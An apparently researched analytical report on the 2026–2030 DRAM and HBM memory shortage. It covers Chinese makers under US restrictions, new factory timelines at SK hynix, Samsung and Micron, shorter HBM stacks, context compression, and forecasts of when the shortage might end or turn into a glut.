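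CXMT and YMTC are both on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that it links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon took them off in February 2026 and then put them back without explaining why. The Commerce Department also restricts exports to both, YMTC through its Entity List and CXMT through a separate rule, which makes it harder for them to obtain the American technology they need to produce more chips.

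These controls limit how much Apple's proposal could help everyone else. If CXMT is already selling everything it makes, any chip that Apple buys is one that Huawei or another Chinese customer doesn't get. That customer would turn to Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Apple would gain a fourth supplier to bargain with, but the total supply of memory would not change. It would rise only if Apple's orders led CXMT to expand faster, which would require more chipmaking machines.

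CXMT has a stronger incentive to expand than its three larger rivals. With 9% of the market, it gains revenue from extra output even at an elasticity of 0.2, while the lower prices mostly reduce its rivals' revenue. That may be one reason the three oppose opening the American market to Chinese makers. Their opposition doesn't show that they have an agreement, because a company acting alone would also prefer to keep a growing competitor out.

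One compromise would allow American companies to use Chinese chips only in products they sell in China. Apple could then use non-Chinese memory in phones for the rest of the world, which would keep Chinese chips out of American homes. The compromise would address worries about tampering and spying better than worries about strategy, because CXMT and YMTC could still spend what they earn from American companies on catching up. According to CSIS, experts think the economic and security trade-offs need much more study.

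## New factories, designs that use less memory, and forecasts to 2030

All three large memory makers are building factories while the price-fixing lawsuit against them continues. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, up from 48.4 trillion in 2023, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Micron expected to invest about $25 billion in the six months to early March 2027, more than three times what it spent in the whole year to August 2023. Most of the increase will go into buildings rather than machines, according to 鲍 (2026) in *美光电话会*. A factory started at the end of 2026 is unlikely to produce memory before 2029.

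### From decision to output

After a company approves a factory, it puts up the building and fits out a clean room with filtered air, power and purified water. It then installs and tests the machines. Once production starts, engineers spend months raising the yield.

SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju shows how fast a factory project can go on a good site, in this case next to an older factory that already did part of the work on HBM. SK hynix approved the project in April 2024, planned to start building within weeks and aimed to finish in November 2025. It planned to begin production in February 2026, according to Gizmochina's *SK Hynix to fast track fab openings as memory demand spikes* (2026). It expects M15X to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, as 권 and 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. That would be about 32 months from approval to full output.

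Before building at its new site in Yongin, south of Seoul, SK hynix had to compensate landowners, check for archaeological remains and bring in power, water and roads. This work was only 26% complete in April 2024. By early November 2026, the first phase of the first factory there, Y1, was 85.6% complete, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. SK hynix plans to open the first clean room in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter. As Notebookcheck pointed out, opening a clean room only lets the company start installing and testing machines, so news of an opening can mislead buyers about when production will start.

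| Step | M15X | Yongin Y1, first phase | Yongin Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to start of construction | Under a month | 8 months | 11 months |
| Start of construction to finished building or first clean room | 19 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| Finished building or first clean room to first production | 3 months | 8–10 months | – |
| First production to full capacity | 10 months | – | – |

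SK hynix's board approved the company's second Yongin factory, Y2, in August 2026 and expects its first clean room in June 2029 (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*). If Y2 then takes as long to produce its first wafers as SK hynix plans for Y1, it will add no supply before February 2030, three and a half years after approval.

Improving yield is much quicker. TrendForce reported that Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026 and had approached 80% by August. Raising yield from 60% to 80% produces a third more working stacks from the same wafers. The gains shrink as yield rises, so going from 80% to 90% would add only an eighth.

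Money alone can't speed up construction much. In *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, attributed delays partly to shortages of skilled construction workers, complex permits and the need for more electricity. Equipment also takes a long time to arrive. According to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*, SK hynix was placing the first equipment orders for Y1 in July 2026, about 15 months before the first wafers.

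### The main projects

Memory makers can add capacity fastest in existing buildings. Samsung is adding ordinary DRAM lines in idle clean-room space at its Hwaseong site. Micron bought a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, with about 300,000 square feet of clean-room space, and expects significant shipments from it in mid-2027.

| Company | Factory | Planned milestone |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
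| Samsung | P4, Pyeongtaek | Full operation by the end of 2026 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | Significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron | ID1, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK hynix | Y1, Yongin | First wafers in late 2027, second phase finished in June 2028 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | Production in 2028 |
| Micron | ID2, Idaho | First wafers in late 2028 |
| SK hynix | Y2, Yongin | First clean room in June 2029 |

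Çelebi's *Samsung bets big on AI with a new Pyeongtaek chip line* (2025) reports that Samsung put its P5 factory on hold in 2023, during the last glut, because demand for phone and PC chips was weak. Samsung began main construction in July 2026, about six months ahead of schedule, and is preparing a second factory beside it. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) cited a Korean report that the two together could match the capacity of Samsung's four existing Pyeongtaek factories.

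Micron has brought its dates forward too. In September 2025 it expected the first wafers from ID1 in the second half of 2027. It broke ground in New York in January 2026. A new plant in Singapore should add to its HBM packaging capacity in the first half of 2027 but won't make DRAM wafers.

New factories usually start small. SK hynix's first equipment orders for Y1 cover about 20,000 wafers a month, roughly 3% of Burch's estimate of the company's existing capacity. Y1 will eventually have six clean rooms, so most of its capacity will come later.

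Much of the new capacity will also go to HBM. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 22% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later. Ordinary DRAM's share would then fall from 78% to 70%, so makers would have to raise total wafer production by about 11% just to keep making the same number of ordinary DRAM wafers. For Samsung and SK hynix alone, that is almost 150,000 more wafers a month. DIGITIMES's *Samsung's P4 HBM push could worsen DRAM crunch in 2027* reported that Samsung was preparing to use much of P4's clean room for HBM. Phone and PC makers may therefore see little benefit from the factories that finish first.

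### Fewer extra bits from each wafer

A factory's output depends on three things:

bits per month = wafers per month × working dies per wafer × bits per die

Memory makers used to get much of their growth by shrinking the parts of each chip. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read reliably, so when engineers shrink the cell, they make the capacitor narrower and taller, which is harder to manufacture and takes more steps.

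As Micron found in 2023, those steps use up part of the gain. If a new process puts 20% more bits on each wafer but needs 15% more machine time per wafer, total output from the same machines rises only 4%. SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, told analysts that finer processes were becoming less able to raise output (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*). Some of the company's investment therefore pays for changing processes rather than adding capacity.

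A different cell layout could fit more bits into the same area without finer features. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature they can make. Today's cells take up 6F², so a 4F² cell would fit 50% more bits. SK hynix is developing 4F² cells and 3D DRAM, which stacks cells in layers inside one die, but it plans to get as much as it can from the 6F² design first.

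HBM makes the problem worse because each generation needs more wafer area. Samsung expects the dies for HBM4E and HBM5, the next two generations, to be larger and to need more metal wiring steps. Even at today's trade ratio of about three, raising HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% cuts total bits from the same wafers by about 6%. At a ratio of 3.5, that 30% share would produce 14% fewer HBM bits than at a ratio of three.

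Anyone who forecasts memory supply by counting wafers will overestimate it. SK hynix's managers went further and told analysts that more factories don't mean more supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. This is an overstatement, since the company expects its output to grow.

### Buildings first, machines later

SK hynix is building the shells of its new factories early, but will open clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires. Its August press release described the same policy for Y2 and M17, a flash memory factory in Cheongju, according to w.media's *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs* (2026). Samsung follows a similar "Shell First" strategy at P5, as Hornbeck (2026) reported in *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production*.

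The building takes longer than any other part of a factory but is far from the most expensive. At M15X, SK hynix planned to spend 5.3 trillion won on construction, about a quarter at most of a total budget of more than 20 trillion. A company with an empty shell has finished the slowest work and can postpone most of the spending. It also avoids large depreciation charges on idle machines, the cost that hurt Micron badly in 2023.

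A factory shell lets a memory maker add supply faster later, but it doesn't guarantee that supply. SK hynix could finish Y1's building and leave several of its six clean rooms empty if prices started to fall. Announced projects therefore overstate how much capacity the makers have committed to. This flexibility would help a company that wanted to keep memory scarce, which is what the plaintiffs in the lawsuit suspect, but a cautious company acting alone would also want it after the losses of 2023.

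The company can't match machines to demand very precisely either. If it orders them 15 months before production, it has to guess what customers will want that far ahead.

### Shorter stacks

Until new factories open, accelerator designers can spread the available HBM over more accelerators by using shorter stacks. For example, 96 working DRAM dies make eight stacks of 12 dies, enough for one accelerator that uses eight stacks, such as Nvidia's Rubin. The same dies make 12 stacks of eight dies, enough for one and a half accelerators.

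An HBM4 die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, and an HBM4E die holds 32 gigabits, or 4 gigabytes.

| Product | Stacks from 96 dies | Capacity per stack | Total capacity | Capacity of an accelerator with eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 12-high | 8 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4, 8-high | 12 | 24 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| HBM4E, 12-high | 8 | 48 GB | 384 GB | 384 GB |
| HBM4E, 8-high | 12 | 32 GB | 384 GB | 256 GB |

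Switching from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E cuts each accelerator's memory by only 11% and the number of memory dies by a third. The saving in wafers is smaller because HBM4E dies are larger. If they were 20% larger, for example, the switch would save 20% of the wafer area rather than 33%.

Shorter stacks are also easier to make. At the 98% success rate per layer assumed earlier, 85% of 8-high stacks work, compared with 78% of 12-high ones. The 96 dies would therefore yield about ten working 8-high stacks or six working 12-high ones.

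An accelerator with shorter stacks can read memory just as fast, because every stack has the same number of data pins whatever its height, but it holds less. After loading the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 70B, an accelerator with 288 gigabytes has room for three contexts of 128,000 tokens, while one with 256 gigabytes has room for two.

SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and cited their interest in shorter stacks as evidence of the shortage. It has planned for some customers to move from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E, but didn't name them. According to press reports, Nvidia was planning to use some 8-high stacks and had lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4.

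Using shorter stacks stretches the HBM supply but uses up other scarce parts faster. Each stack has its own base die, so 96 DRAM dies need 12 base dies in stacks of eight, compared with eight base dies in stacks of 12. The extra accelerators also need processor dies and packaging.

### Smaller and older memory in servers

Cloud companies are also spreading ordinary DRAM across more servers. In June, Micron raised its forecast for growth in server sales in 2026 from the low double digits to the high teens. It estimated that this was partly because customers were putting slightly less memory in each server than it had expected, so that they could ship more machines.

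High prices are also pushing customers to reuse DRAM from older data centers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*. Since DDR4 and DDR5 aren't interchangeable, operators have to keep older servers running or buy expansion hardware that accepts the old modules. Reuse can help for a while, but operators can recover each module only once, and many old modules have little useful life left. Counterpoint argued that reports of companies installing less DRAM didn't show weaker demand. That is reasonable if the companies can't get enough memory, since they would then install more once supply improved.

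### Compressing the stored context

Software can reduce the memory an AI model needs for each user. In March 2026 Google publicized TurboQuant, a method that can cut each number in the stored context from 16 bits to about three. It first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, which spreads unusually large values evenly across the list. It can then round every number coarsely without losing much accuracy. A small correction reduces the error that rounding causes in the model's calculations. Developers can use TurboQuant without retraining the model.

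For Llama 3 70B, a context of 128,000 tokens would shrink from 43 gigabytes to about 8. An accelerator with 384 gigabytes of HBM could then hold 30 of these contexts instead of five. At the HBM4 speeds used earlier, it could generate a total of about 1,030 tokens a second for 30 users, 5.6 times the 185 it could generate for five.

This example is close to the best case. The weights still take up 140 gigabytes, so a service with short contexts would gain much less. The gain would also be smaller for the many companies that already compress stored contexts to eight or four bits. Compressing stored contexts does little for training, which doesn't need them.

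Whether compression reduces the demand for memory depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If the cost per token falls by a factor of k, and usage has a price elasticity of e, the memory needed is multiplied by k^(e−1). With k at 5.6 and an elasticity of 0.5, companies would need about 42% as much memory as before. They would need the same amount at an elasticity of 1, and 2.4 times as much at 1.5.

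Compression probably won't cut orders in the short run. Cloud companies can't get enough accelerators, so they would use the freed memory to serve waiting customers or offer longer contexts. SK hynix treats the growth of stored contexts as a reason to sell more flash storage. Demand for server memory kept rising after March, but other causes were pushing it up, so the rise is weak evidence about TurboQuant's effect. Compression should matter more later, if demand for AI services levels off and companies can run them on hardware they already own.

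### Processor wafers as the next limit

Advanced processor wafers could become the next limit on accelerators, though a shortage would probably affect phones and PCs first. Epoch AI estimates that the four large accelerator designers used only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2025. If their use grew 70% a year and total capacity grew 20%, their share would reach 24% in 2027 and 34% in 2028. They could gain that share by outbidding phone and PC companies, much as cloud companies did for DRAM.

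Samsung, which makes memory as well as processors for other companies, expects demand for its 8-nanometer and finer processes to exceed what it can produce. Its HBM4 memory adds to this demand because Samsung makes the base dies on a 4-nanometer processor line.

The fall in phone sales won't free as many wafers as one would expect from the shipment figures. Sales have fallen mostly among cheap phones, which rarely use the newest processes, while Apple, a very large buyer of advanced wafers, was shipping more phones in mid-2026. Designers also can't move a finished chip design to another process without reworking it, so one process could run short while others still had spare capacity.

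New processor factories, like memory factories, take years to build. But accelerator designers can outbid many other customers for processor wafers, whereas they already buy nearly all HBM. Before 2028, processor wafers are therefore unlikely to limit accelerator output as severely as HBM does, unless memory supply improves much faster than memory makers expect.

### When forecasters expect the shortage to end

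The International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* gives a similar minimum, "through at least 2027". Neither organization sells memory, and companies that do generally expect a longer shortage.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Interest in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | April | No end before late in the decade | Sells research to the chip industry |
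| Micron | September | Its 2027 and 2028 financial years tighter than 2026 | Sells memory |
| SK hynix | October | Shortage until 2030 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | October | Still tight in 2028 | Sells memory |
| Team Group | November | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Resells memory and profits when its stock gains value |

The first forecast comes from TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026), and Herbst reported Team Group's. Samsung said it based its view on the opinions of market research firms, so that view adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

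Memory makers gain from these predictions, since a customer that believes the shortage will last until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit. But the makers also know their own construction schedules, and their claims about supply are easy to check because almost any factory that could produce much memory by 2028 is already under construction. TechRepublic's *SK hynix Approves $38 Billion Memory Expansion as AI Demand Strains Supply* reported that Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah expected SK hynix's newly approved factories to serve demand from 2029 onward.

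Forecasts of demand are much less certain. SK hynix expects large cloud companies' investment to grow by more than 60% in 2027, and spending on AI data center infrastructure to grow about 40% a year until 2030. At that rate, infrastructure spending would almost quadruple between 2026 and 2030. SK hynix also says it has effectively sold its output through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation.

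Forecasts have also changed quickly. In June, Micron expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, although it couldn't tell when supply would catch up with demand. By the end of September, it expected supply in its 2028 financial year, which ends around the start of September 2028, to be much tighter than in 2026. Memory companies also predicted the current shortage poorly. A forecast for 2030 that depends on four more years of AI spending deserves less confidence than one for 2027.

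### How a glut could happen

Some analysts think the shortage could turn into a surplus by 2028. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors were reconsidering whether AI spending could lead to oversupply. Howell (2026) also pointed to the risk of future overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a September analysis for CSIS.

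Duplicate orders could make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a designer needs 100 HBM stacks and worries that no single maker will deliver them all. If it asks each of the three makers for 60, they receive requests for 180 in total. When supply improves, the designer drops the extra 80. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply, but some of those requests may be duplicates. Deposits and take-or-pay terms discourage duplicate orders, but only from buyers that have agreed to them.

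Financing could also limit cloud companies' purchases. If the four largest invest a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they will need roughly $270 billion more than they planned for 2026. Their latest annual free cash flow was $62 billion, so they would have to find about $200 billion from higher earnings, savings or debt. If lenders lost confidence in AI revenue, the companies could have to cut orders even while they still wanted more accelerators.

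The new factories will reach production at about the same time. Tongluo, ID1, Y1, P5 and ID2 all have milestones between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, and Chinese makers are expanding too. Herbst reported that Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028 and has warned that past booms ended when new supply like this arrived.

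Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow 50% over 2026–2028. Omdia, a research firm cited by SK hynix, expects DRAM demand to grow 19% a year until 2030, or about 69% over three years. Supply could keep up if the number of bits per wafer rose about 4% a year, which seems possible even with slower technical progress and more HBM. If supply grew at that rate but demand grew only 10% a year, supply would be about 27% larger than demand after three years. For buyers to absorb the excess, prices would have to fall by about 38% if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, or 69% if it were 0.2.

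SK hynix's plan to delay machines would soften such a fall, as would buyers returning for cheaper phones and PCs. Long-term agreements would protect part of the makers' revenue. But each maker can slow only its own expansion, and by the time orders weaken, it will already have paid for the machines due to start producing over the following year.
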